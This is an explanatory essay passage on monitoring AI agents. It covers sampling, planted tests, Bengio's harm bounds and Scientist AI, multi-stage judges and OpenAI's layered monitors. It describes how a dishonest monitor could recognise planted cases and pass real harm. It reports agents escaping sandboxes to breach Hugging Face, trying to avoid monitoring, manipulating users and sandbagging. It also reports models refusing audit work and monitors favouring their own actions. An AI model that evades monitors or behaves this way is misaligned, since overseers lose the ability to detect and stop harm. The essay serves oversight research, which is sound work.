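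Developers can also plant cases whose answers they already know. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, says that training and selecting monitors requires a nearly unlimited supply of trajectories with reliable labels. One source it recommends is tasks built so that developers can be certain whether the misbehaviour is present. Planted cases cause no harm, and developers can make as many as they like. Developers need many cases because a monitor that catches 100 out of 100 could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

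Planted cases may also differ from real ones. According to UK AISI, how to show that invented attacks represent what agents do in real use is an unsolved problem.

People can check a monitor on real actions by investigating a random sample after it has given its verdicts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a version of this counterfactual oversight in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any case may become a training example, and the choice is made only after the system has answered. As long as the system can't predict the choice, it can't tell the checked cases from the rest, so good behaviour on the checked cases should mean good behaviour on the others.

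Most samples, however, contain nothing harmful. The monitor in the running example passes 989,911 actions a month, 10 of them harmful. If investigators examine 10,000 of these at random, they have only about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. Christiano's guarantee also concerns behaviour across many cases. If a monitor gave one dishonest verdict a month, a 1% sample would miss it 99% of the time.

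Developers could adjust the size of the sample as they go. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an apple-tasting method that tastes an apparently bad apple with probability

√((m + 1)/t),

where m is the number of mistakes found and t is the number of apples tasted so far. After 10,000 tastings without a mistake, the probability is 1%. If those tastings had revealed 24 mistakes, it would be 5%. The researchers kept a separate count for each kind of decision, so that common ones didn't crowd out rare ones. A monitor's developers could likewise count database deletions separately from routine file edits.

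Checking some verdicts more often than others can distort a monitor's rewards. Suppose developers investigate every flag but only 1% of the actions passed as safe, and give 1 point for each verdict they confirm. If an action has probability p of being unsafe, flagging it earns p points on average and passing it earns (1 − p)/100. The monitor then does better by flagging any action with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe, whereas the threshold would be 50% if every verdict were checked. Dividing each reward by the probability that the verdict is checked restores the 50% threshold.

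Running several monitors with different thresholds would reveal some outcomes that would go unseen with a single monitor. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies this idea to bail decisions, where one judge might release a defendant whom another would keep in jail. If software assigns actions to strict and lenient monitors at random, the lenient ones let through some actions that the strict ones would have stopped. But the outcomes of actions that every monitor blocks remain unknown, and the lenient monitors let through more harm.

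### Choosing one case and confirming it

Stuart Armstrong's confirmed selective oracle makes a choice that people can verify later. In his example, the oracle names one of 1,000 stocks, and a year later the oracle's owners enter that stock's rank by growth. The oracle's only goal is to minimize this number, so nobody has to define truth for it. Armstrong warned that the goal is unsafe in itself, since an oracle that escaped could arrange for a low number. He therefore required strict physical confinement and a complete reset between questions.

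Armstrong and O'Rourke give a matching reward for a list of n options. If the chosen option turns out to have rank r, the reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best choice and 0 for the worst.

A monitor could use the same scheme to choose which of 1,000 actions most deserves an investigation. As in Armstrong's funding example, investigators would compare its choice with a random one, but they wouldn't know which was which. They would reward the monitor if its choice proved more harmful. The monitor's answer carries about 10 bits. Investigators can judge a blocked action from the record without letting it happen. However, the monitor names one action even if 20 are harmful or none are, and it gets its reward only when the investigation ends. The scheme suits deciding what people should review, but it is far too slow for deciding whether a command may run now.

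### Testing a developer's claims

Rewards apply during training, so developers also need to check the monitor they use. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current internal traffic. Outsiders have little way to verify such results.

In November 2026, two writers proposed a way round this for Apollo Research: monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want independent evaluators to work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. They list six claims, starting with these:

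| Claim | What the developer asserts |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitors watch every setting in which the company uses its agents internally |
| Capability | If an agent started operating inside the company without authorisation, the monitors would detect it |
| Trust | The monitors themselves are trusted |

Coverage is the easiest to check, because evaluators can compare the list of agent runs with the list of runs the monitor judged. Coverage also limits how many harmful actions the monitor can catch. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks, but checks only 95% of all harmful actions, catches 85.5% overall. Evaluators can test capability with planted cases and past incidents.

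Trust is much harder to establish, because a dishonest monitor could still have a high detection rate. Evaluators would have to look at other evidence, such as how the developer trained the monitor, who can change it, and whether it is more lenient towards copies of itself. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

The proposal addresses whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor and disclose the incident properly. It deliberately leaves out blocking and sandboxes, so a monitor could satisfy the claims and still raise the alarm too late to prevent harm.

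Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the general method, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish what they find. In a first trial, now under way, six Apollo Research staff are spending four months inside OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are mainly studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, but will also study whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. A monitor that passes a test may be a different model three months later. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, run continuously, and lead to detailed reports at least every three months.

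### When the monitor recognises a test

A monitor that can tell planted cases from real ones can behave well on the planted ones and misbehave on the real ones. Apollo Research warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests may appear harmless in testing and act differently in use. It expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have noticed a test.

Suppose a developer adds 1,000 planted harmful actions to the 100 real ones in the running example, and a dishonest monitor tries to let the real ones through. If it can't tell the plants from the real actions, any harmful action it passes has a 91% chance of being a plant, and the developer will soon catch it. If it recognises 990 of the plants, it can flag those and pass everything else. The developer then measures a true positive rate of 99% on the plants, while all 100 real harmful actions go ahead.

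Adding more planted cases of the same kind doesn't help much, because the monitor recognises nearly all of those too. Developers can make planted cases harder to recognise by building them from real sessions, and they can test whether another model can tell them from ordinary traffic. If it can, the monitor probably can too, but the monitor may also succeed where the other model fails.

Investigators can test a monitor on recorded incidents, which are real, but the monitor may have read about them in its training data. They can also check current actions, chosen at random after the monitor has given its verdict. The monitor can't recognise these, but so few are harmful that a dishonest monitor might go undetected for months. Investigators are more likely to catch it if they sample most heavily from the actions that could do the most damage, because a dishonest monitor has most reason to falsify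 its verdicts on those.

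## A monitor that bounds the probability of harm

Rewards and tests are ways to keep a monitor honest when it might gain from lying. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, instead proposes building a monitor that has no goals. It would learn how the world works and report the probability that an action breaks a safety rule. Ordinary software would then block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

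Even a monitor with no goals could be wrong about the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for an estimate of the probability of harm that is very unlikely to be too low. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows who. If the committee votes, the member who is right may lose. If it adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, its estimate can't be lower than the correct one. But some theories are far-fetched, so the committee needs a way to ignore those without ignoring the true one.

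### One action and three hypotheses

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, and the monitor has three hypotheses about what the folder contains. It first gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/3, called the prior. It then reads in the record that nobody has opened the folder for three months, and calculates how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis. Following Bayes' rule, it multiplies each prior by that probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the new weights, called posteriors.

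| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Posterior | Probability that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a spare copy | 1/3 | 45% | 90% | 0.1% |
| B: files that another program sometimes needs | 1/3 | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| C: the only copy of customer records | 1/3 | 1% | 2% | 90% |

The obvious estimate is the average, with each hypothesis counted according to its posterior:

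0.9 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 2.2%.

To find a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic, the cautious method picks the one with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. It then reports that hypothesis's probability of harm. The three products are 0.0009, 0.0032 and 0.018, so the monitor picks C and reports 90%.

A limit of 5% is right when a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At that limit, a monitor using the average allows the deletion, and one using the cautious estimate blocks it. If the weights are reliable, the average is the better guide, because C is false 98% of the time. The cautious estimate is for developers who want protection even if C is true.

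### Independent observations

Bengio and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source. It also assumes a list of hypotheses, possibly infinite, that includes the true one with a prior above zero. No two hypotheses on the list may make identical predictions. Under these assumptions, the true hypothesis's posterior approaches 1 as observations accumulate, and from some point on it remains the highest.

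After that point, the cautious estimate can't be lower than the true probability of harm. Let w be the true hypothesis's posterior and h its probability of harm, and let w′ and h′ be the same quantities for the hypothesis the monitor picks. The monitor picks the hypothesis for which the product of these two quantities is largest, so w′h′ ≥ wh. The true hypothesis has the highest posterior, so w′ ≤ w, and therefore h′ ≥ h.

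Developers can't tell from the theorem when they have reached that point, and before then the estimate can be badly wrong. If C's posterior were 0.1%, its product would be 0.0009, so the monitor would pick B and report 4%. The software would then allow the deletion even if C were true.

### Observations that the agent influences

An agent's monitor doesn't get independent observations, because what the agent does now affects what the monitor sees next. The second theorem doesn't assume independence, and it also allows hypotheses that make identical predictions. It holds from the first observation on, but only with probability 1 − δ, where the developers choose δ.

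The theorem relies on a limit to how badly the evidence can mislead. If the true hypothesis has prior P, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δP is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by the true hypothesis's posterior. Nobody can expect to profit by holding this stock, so the chance that its price ever rises twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. In the example, P is 1/3, so with δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true hypothesis's posterior never falls below 1/60, about 1.7%. C's posterior is 2%, so the monitor can't yet rule it out.

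The monitor ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it, and reports the highest probability of harm among those it keeps. If

α < δP,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

In the example, an α of 1.5% satisfies this condition for δ = 5%, and the monitor then keeps all three hypotheses and reports 90%. With an α of 5%, it drops C and reports 4%, but the theorem then holds only for a δ above 15%. A simpler bound in the same paper needs no ranking and divides the largest product by δP. Here it gives 0.018 ÷ (1/60) = 1.08, which is useless because every probability is at most 1.

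The 5% risk of failure covers all the actions together, so an agent can't raise it by trying many different actions. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average error rate. But the theorem bounds the probability of harm for each action separately. If each of a million actions had a 0.1% chance of doing harm, about 1,000 of them would do so.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are on or off, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's payout is the number of its features that are on and pay, plus random noise. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit set near the best lever's expected average, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough to calculate every posterior exactly.

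An agent played 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each, and a monitor blocked any lever whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a limit.

| Estimate the monitor used | Result |
|---|---|
| The true probability, which no real monitor would know | Almost no explosions with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| The average over all hypotheses | No explosions with a low limit, frequent ones with a higher limit |
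| The cautious estimate, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because the monitor blocked almost everything |
| The cautious estimate, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because the monitor blocked very little |

Even perfect knowledge doesn't help much with a limit of 10%, since a 10% chance of an explosion on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% chance of at least one. For middling values of α, the cautious estimate did about as well as the average. For the theorem to hold with 95% probability, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the end of the range where the monitor blocked almost everything.

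However, the experiment favored the average because the monitor's prior was exactly right. The prior gave each of the 1,024 lists the same weight, and the hidden list was equally likely to be any of them. The cautious estimate should be more useful when the prior is poor, which this game didn't test.

In a separate test without blocking, the estimates with a large α were usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. The overall share of estimates that were high enough still looked good because of less dangerous actions, so developers shouldn't judge the estimates by that share.

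### A predictor with nothing to gain

These theorems assume that the monitor honestly reports what it calculates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) sets out Scientist AI, a design meant to give a very capable system no reason to misreport. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that the statement is true (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*).

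In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the unwanted goals of today's models to two parts of their training. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals of their own, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. The Predictor's training would avoid both.

To keep the Predictor from imitating people, software would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements and proven theorems would be entered as facts. Almost everything else would be entered as a record of who said what and when, and the Predictor would have to infer whether it was true. The Predictor would then learn to explain a person's threat or lie instead of copying it.

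The developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never use the effects of its answers as a training signal, to avoid rewarding it for influencing events. They also couldn't choose between two versions of the Predictor based on what happened after people used them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A Predictor trained on fixed data gains nothing by making its own predictions come true. The counterfactual oracle removes a similar incentive by rewarding only answers that nobody reads.

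The Predictor would also keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder to spread a plan or a coded message over many verdicts. But a monitor usually reads the agent's record, and if that record shows which earlier actions the monitor blocked, the monitor regains some memory of its past verdicts.

As a guardrail, the Predictor would estimate the probability of harm if an action goes ahead and the probability if it doesn't. Software would block the action if the first probability was too far above the second. Comparing the two helps when blocking an action is itself dangerous. For example, if a security update has a 1% chance of causing harm but skipping it has a 5% chance, the software would allow the update.

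The 2026 design makes this comparison in log-odds, where odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The software therefore limits the factor by which the odds may rise. A rise from one in ten million to one in a million multiplies the odds by 10, while a rise from 20% to 50% multiplies them by only 4. A limit of 5 would block the first rise and allow the second. Developers would probably want to limit the probability itself as well.

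The Predictor is meant to match the average over hypotheses, not the cautious estimate. In the folder example, an ideal Predictor would report 2.2%, and any extra caution would have to come from a lower limit or a safety margin. The Predictor can also explain its probabilities in writing. A judge with no motive to mislead could safely write at length, so the case for Scientist AI as a monitor depends much less on short answers than the case for a low-bandwidth oracle does.

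### The chance of training a dishonest one

Removing the reward for dishonesty doesn't prove that training will produce an honest Predictor, since a dangerous one could still turn up by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this in the 2026 paper. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they do on the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share, then

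probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If one random Predictor in a billion were dangerous (R) and training made dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common (C), the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, or very large errors, which random Predictors would rarely produce. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training favours answers for their consequences.

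The inequality is proved, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but does not give a finished algorithm. It concedes that one of its central requirements, training that is indifferent to consequences, is hard to confirm by observing how a system behaves.

The argument about coordination is weaker for a monitor than for a general adviser. A monitor may need to give only one false "safe" on a critical action to let a catastrophe through. If a modest error is enough to produce that answer, the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare no longer applies. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger agents built on the Predictor.

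### Where the guarantees could fail

Both 2024 theorems require the true hypothesis to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it is missing. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the monitor considers only two hypotheses, a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. The monitor assigns almost all its probability to one bias, then to the other, and keeps switching forever. With independent data, the posteriors concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, but a hypothesis can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

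The 2026 paper allows any hypothesis that someone could write in ordinary language, mathematics or code, with much higher priors for shorter ones. The truth is then plausibly on the list, but the cautious bound could become unusable. If the prior halves with every extra bit of length, a true hypothesis 1,000 bits long has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. The monitor must then keep a vast number of hypotheses, and at least one of them will probably predict disaster from almost any action. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed this excessive caution as an open problem. They suggested having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, so that the monitor could learn which actions are harmless. They also hoped to find bounds that work with hypotheses that each explain only part of the world.

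Someone also has to specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues would let developers write the rule in ordinary language and have the monitor weigh different interpretations of it, so that it doesn't commit to a wrong one. Telling real harm from recorded harm is harder. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the logs show it. While the logs are accurate, both fit the data equally well. If an agent then tampers with the logs, the second hypothesis starts to fit the data better, even though the first is true.

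The cautious method offers a partial answer. With a small enough α, the monitor will very probably keep both hypotheses until the first successful tampering. If tampering counts as harm under the true hypothesis, the monitor can then block that first attempt. It has to block every attempt, though, because a single successful tampering corrupts the evidence.

Exact posteriors can't feasibly be computed for anything much larger than the slot machine, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that such estimates can approach the exact answer given more computing power, without needing unlimited data, so the bounds could get better as AI advances. But the guarantee covers the exact answer, not the network's estimate, and finding the cautious hypotheses is much harder than estimating the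 posteriors. The agent might also learn which actions the network underestimates, a danger that Bengio and colleagues list as unsolved. The 2026 safety case recommends safety margins and withholding answers when errors could be large, but doesn't cover inputs that someone has designed to mislead the Predictor.

### Predicting and acting

Other critics doubt that a predictor is as different from an agent as the proposal requires. In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D pointed out that an AI that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. He also expected a powerful enough predictor to form hypotheses about itself, so that persistent errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as goals, even if it had no hidden aims. He thought the approach was promising but expected its protections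 to fail at superhuman ability.

A reply in the same discussion accepted that agency is a matter of degree but argued that the degree matters. A system trained to raise a company's share price over several years is almost certain to become a powerful agent, while one trained only on the accuracy of its answers is much less likely to become one. An agent's outputs also depend on how people will respond to them, whereas an oracle's should depend only on what is true.

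For a monitor, the chess example matters most if software uses the harm estimates to choose among many proposed actions, because the estimates then steer the agent. A monitor that can only block actions above a limit has far less influence. The worry about self-knowledge is harder to dismiss. The 2026 design doesn't try to prevent self-knowledge in the Predictor, because the Predictor has to predict the effects of its own answers. For protection against errors that act like goals, the design again relies on the argument that harmful patterns of error are rare.

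*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a different objection, that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing. It must either act and see what happens, or start with assumptions about causes. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before effects. The 2026 design assumes this, and its data would include the results of experiments people ran. That may be enough for familiar commands, but it is less likely to be enough for an action unlike any in the data. The post argues that the full plan can't work, but favors trying the short-term version, in which a model learns to suggest what might go wrong with a request.

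### What LawZero has produced

By late 2026, LawZero had published the theory but not a working guardrail. Its research page also lists an experiment in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected two kinds of disturbance to their activations, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one kind during training and sometimes add the other during use, so a model might be able to detect whether it is in training without any clue from the text. This would make it harder to test a monitor that behaves well only in training.

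In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI, and in September LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany. In an April interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that a guardrail would come first and an agent built on the same principles later. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. A full-scale model would cost billions, and critics argue that it may arrive too late to matter.

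## What a flag sets off: blocking, review and retraining

Bengio's guardrail would respond to a high estimate of harm only by blocking the action. Developers of today's monitors can use a one-bit flag to stop an agent immediately, alert an engineer, or add an entry to a log that may go unread.

| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action before it runs | The harm doesn't happen | The agent loses a step, and perhaps the whole task |
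| Pause the session | The harm goes no further | All the agent's work waits until someone restarts it |
| Send the action to a second judge | The second judge may confirm the flag or wrongly cancel it | The second judge may cancel the flag, at the cost of some computing |
| Alert a person | The person can step in, if there is still time | The person loses a few minutes |
| Record the flag for later | People find out, and can repair some of the damage | Almost nothing is lost |

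Software also has to handle a monitor that gives no verdict. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked several models to look for misbehaviour in agents' logs, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused. Treating a refusal as "safe" lets the agent run unwatched, while treating it as a flag stops the agent from working at all.

### What 10,089 flags are worth

The monitor in the running example flags 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. If software blocks every flagged action, it prevents 90 harms but also stops 9,999 harmless actions. That is worthwhile if missing one harm is more than 9,999/90, or about 111, times as bad as blocking one harmless action.

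A leaked customer database does more harm than 111 delayed file edits. But the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the month's flags take 841 hours, which is full-time work for about five people. Those people would find a real problem in about one of every 112 flags, and they would probably become less careful, as Anthropic's paid testers did after 50 requests.

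Hall and Thompson measured this burden on logs that METR had recorded of models doing its test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour. At a 5% false positive rate, the best AI judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. However, most of the sandbagging cases came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their work.

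According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in the study. That ratio is far lower than 111 to 1, mainly because misbehaviour was more common. If a judge catches 98% of misbehaviour and flags 5% of harmless logs, the study's ratio implies that about 3% of the logs contained misbehaviour. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same judge would raise about 510 false alarms for every real catch.

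Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested aren't good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate works by subtracting the expected false alarms. If a share F of actions gets a flag, and the monitor's true and false positive rates are t and f, then the base rate is

(F − f) / (t − f).

In the running example, F is 1.0089%, and the formula correctly gives 0.01%, or 100 harmful actions. But if the developer believed the false positive rate was 0.99% when it was 1%, the estimate would be 212. The same mistake hardly matters when 3% of logs contain misbehaviour. So Hall and Thompson's conclusion holds for common problems like reward hacking, but applies much less to rare ones.

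### Checking before or after the action

Checking before execution delays every action, including the 99% that the monitor will pass. If each check takes one second, the delays for the million actions in the running example add up to a total of 278 hours a month. Checking afterwards causes no delay, so the developer can use a slower and more thorough judge, which can also take the action's results into account.

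People who check afterwards can only repair the damage, and some damage is permanent. They can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't make a stranger forget a password. If later review could undo 95% of the damage, blocking would prevent only the remaining 5%, which over 90 harmful actions is equivalent to 4.5 harms. Leaving aside the effort of that review, blocking would be worth its 9,999 false alarms only if a missed harm were more than 2,222 times as bad as a false alarm. If nothing could be undone, the threshold would be 111 times.

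A developer can treat actions differently depending on whether they are reversible. Software could hold payments, deletions and messages to outsiders until the monitor has checked them, but let edits to a private copy of the code go ahead before the check is finished. The developer has to decide in advance which actions count as reversible, though, and a series of reversible steps can have a permanent result.

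Checking afterwards works better when harm takes a long time to develop. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the time OpenAI reported on the incident, it had a monitor for agents' written reasoning that hadn't been running in July. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that this monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". OpenAI was judging its own monitor in hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it, but with a day's warning, even a slow response could have prevented the breach.

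For faster harm, stopping the agent quickly matters as much as noticing the harm quickly. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that acts 23 times a minute, as in the running example, would take about 13 more actions in that time. If people took 30 minutes to decide on the order, the agent would take almost 700 actions while they decided.

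Late checks can still be accurate. The research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a test of after-the-fact monitoring in which one team repeatedly improved the attacks and another improved the monitor. The miss rate fell to 6%. A monitor that reads the whole run has more evidence than one that must judge the next command. A developer could use both, with a quick check for permanent actions and a thorough one for everything else.

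Blocking also needs evidence about the particular action. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested whether probes on a model's activations can identify a harmful action before the model produces it. They tried three methods on three families of models, and all three gave negative results. As their title suggests, a probe may respond to the model's situation rather than to what it is about to do. If so, blocking on its flag would stop harmless and harmful actions alike whenever the situation looked dangerous. Such a probe would be more useful for choosing which actions to review.

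### Adding a second judge

Most of the false alarms needn't reach a person if a second judge reviews the flags first. Suppose the second judge keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first judge | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second judge | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |

About 285 flags remain. At five minutes each, they take one person about three days instead of occupying five people for a month.

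The second judge removes about 9,800 false alarms a month but also cancels 4.5 correct flags. That is worthwhile unless one missed harm is worse than about 2,200 false alarms. If it is, the developer should keep blocking everything the first judge flags and use the second judge only to decide which blocks people look at first.

Running two judges in sequence also saves computation. Suppose the first judge uses one unit of computation per action and the second uses 100. Running the second judge on all one million actions would take 100 million units. Running the first on everything and the second only on the 10,089 actions it flags takes about 2 million. The saving can be larger when the first judge is a probe. Another edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use systems that start with a probe to catch jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a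 model out of its safety rules. The probes use orders of magnitude less computation than language models doing the same job.

The second judge can't catch a harmful action that the first judge lets through, so the first judge should flag more readily than it would if it worked alone. If the first judge caught 98% of harmful actions and flagged 5% of harmless ones, the second judge would uphold 93 correct flags instead of 85.5, along with 1,000 false ones instead of 200. The first stage of Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Its false positive rate is 8.5%, which would be far too high without a second stage.

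### When both judges make the same mistake

The figure of 200 remaining false alarms assumes that the two judges err independently, meaning that the second judge is no more likely to flag a harmless action if the first has flagged it. The share of harmless actions that both judges flag is then f₁ × f₂, or 0.02%, where f₁ and f₂ are their false positive rates.

Judges usually find the same things suspicious, however. A script that deletes old passwords looks alarming to anyone who reads it quickly. If ρ is the correlation between the two judges' false alarms, the share that both flag is

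f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

If the two judges' false alarms have a correlation of 0.1, about 1,590 remain after the second check, instead of the 200 that would remain if their errors were independent. If the second judge still keeps 95% of the correct flags, the share of flags that are right falls from 30% to 5%. At a correlation of about 0.7, the second judge removes none of the first judge's false alarms.

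A second judge that reads every action to catch what the first missed will catch less if the two make the same mistakes. In a month with 100 harmful actions, the first judge might miss 10 and the second 5. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action about once every two months. If the second judge misses only actions that the first also missed, five a month get past both.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how judges could share mistakes. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it gave much of the reading to AI agents. Hall and Thompson report METR's warning that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the reviewed agent's view of events without question. If two judges share this tendency, both are likely to accept the same excuse.

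A model may also be lenient towards its own work. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, models acting as monitors were up to five times as likely to approve an action when it appeared as their own previous turn in the conversation. The effect came from implicit cues, not from being told who had written the action. So a developer who wants a model to check its own actions should present them in a fresh conversation, as a record to review. Telling the model that someone else wrote them may not be enough.

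OpenAI used its most capable model to monitor agents built on similar models. Its researchers acknowledged that such a monitor might protect the agents and that they needed to measure this. They still preferred the strongest models as monitors, partly because the misbehaviour they saw mostly involved agents focusing too much on finishing the task. As a precaution, several monitors, including some older models, read each trajectory.

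Developers can avoid guessing the correlation between two judges by testing the second only on actions that the first has flagged. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code allow a rough version of this test. The second stage still flagged about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and about 89% of the overreaching actions the first stage had caught. Both stages use the same model and receive the same material, so a second check can help a lot even without a second model. The 89% comes from at most 52 cases, and none of them tested a monitor that would deliberately let an action through.

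### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents has grown from one judge to several. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the version OpenAI made public in March 2026. After each session ended, a single judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the agent's tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

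That version could report harm but not prevent it. In *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, Ellis (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to move towards blocking actions before they run, because some harm is irreversible. By November, OpenAI listed blocking safeguards and sandboxes among its defences, along with monitoring.

The system OpenAI described in October has four successive automated layers: probes on the agent's activations, a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what remains. A random share of unflagged actions, reportedly 5%, also goes up for review.

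In the running example, a 5% sample of the unflagged actions would contain about 49,500 actions, including an average of 0.5 harmful actions. A second judge with a 2% false positive rate would raise about 990 false flags on that sample, five times as many as it would raise on the actions the first judge had flagged. The sample is therefore a poor way to catch harm, but it is more useful for finding out what kinds of action the probes miss, provided the higher layers don't miss them too.

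The judges' answers get longer at each layer. A probe gives a number, while an investigating agent has to describe what it found. OpenAI's system therefore has few-bit output only at the bottom layer, where almost all the judging happens. This makes sense as a way to save money and attention, but it gives little protection against a dishonest judge, because the judges with the most influence over people also write the most.

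METR's investigators were in a similar position in the summer. Hall and Thompson report that METR admitted its work was "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis". METR spent roughly $400,000 on its AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, fully investigating all 10,089 flags in the running example would cost about $3 million a month, and investigating only the 285 that survive a second judge would cost about $88,000.

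The March system showed that agents sometimes tried too hard to get around restrictions. Some tried to avoid monitoring or upload files to the public internet, and some wrote text meant to manipulate a user. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. The monitor had also flagged everything that employees had reported independently, which is reassuring but not a hard test, because employees report only what they notice.

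A correct flag can still leave people unsure what happened. In one flagged session, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually wrote messages that looked like attempts to give the "user" harmful instructions. OpenAI's researchers thought the agent was extremely confused. Others who read the transcript thought it was trying to make the questions stop. A flag of "unsafe" would have been correct in either case, but the two explanations call for different remedies.

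Flags can also lead to public reports. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misbehaviour by its models, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Such reports tell outsiders about particular cases, but outsiders can't use them to work out the monitor's error rates because the developer chooses which cases to report.

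### Giving reviewers a reason

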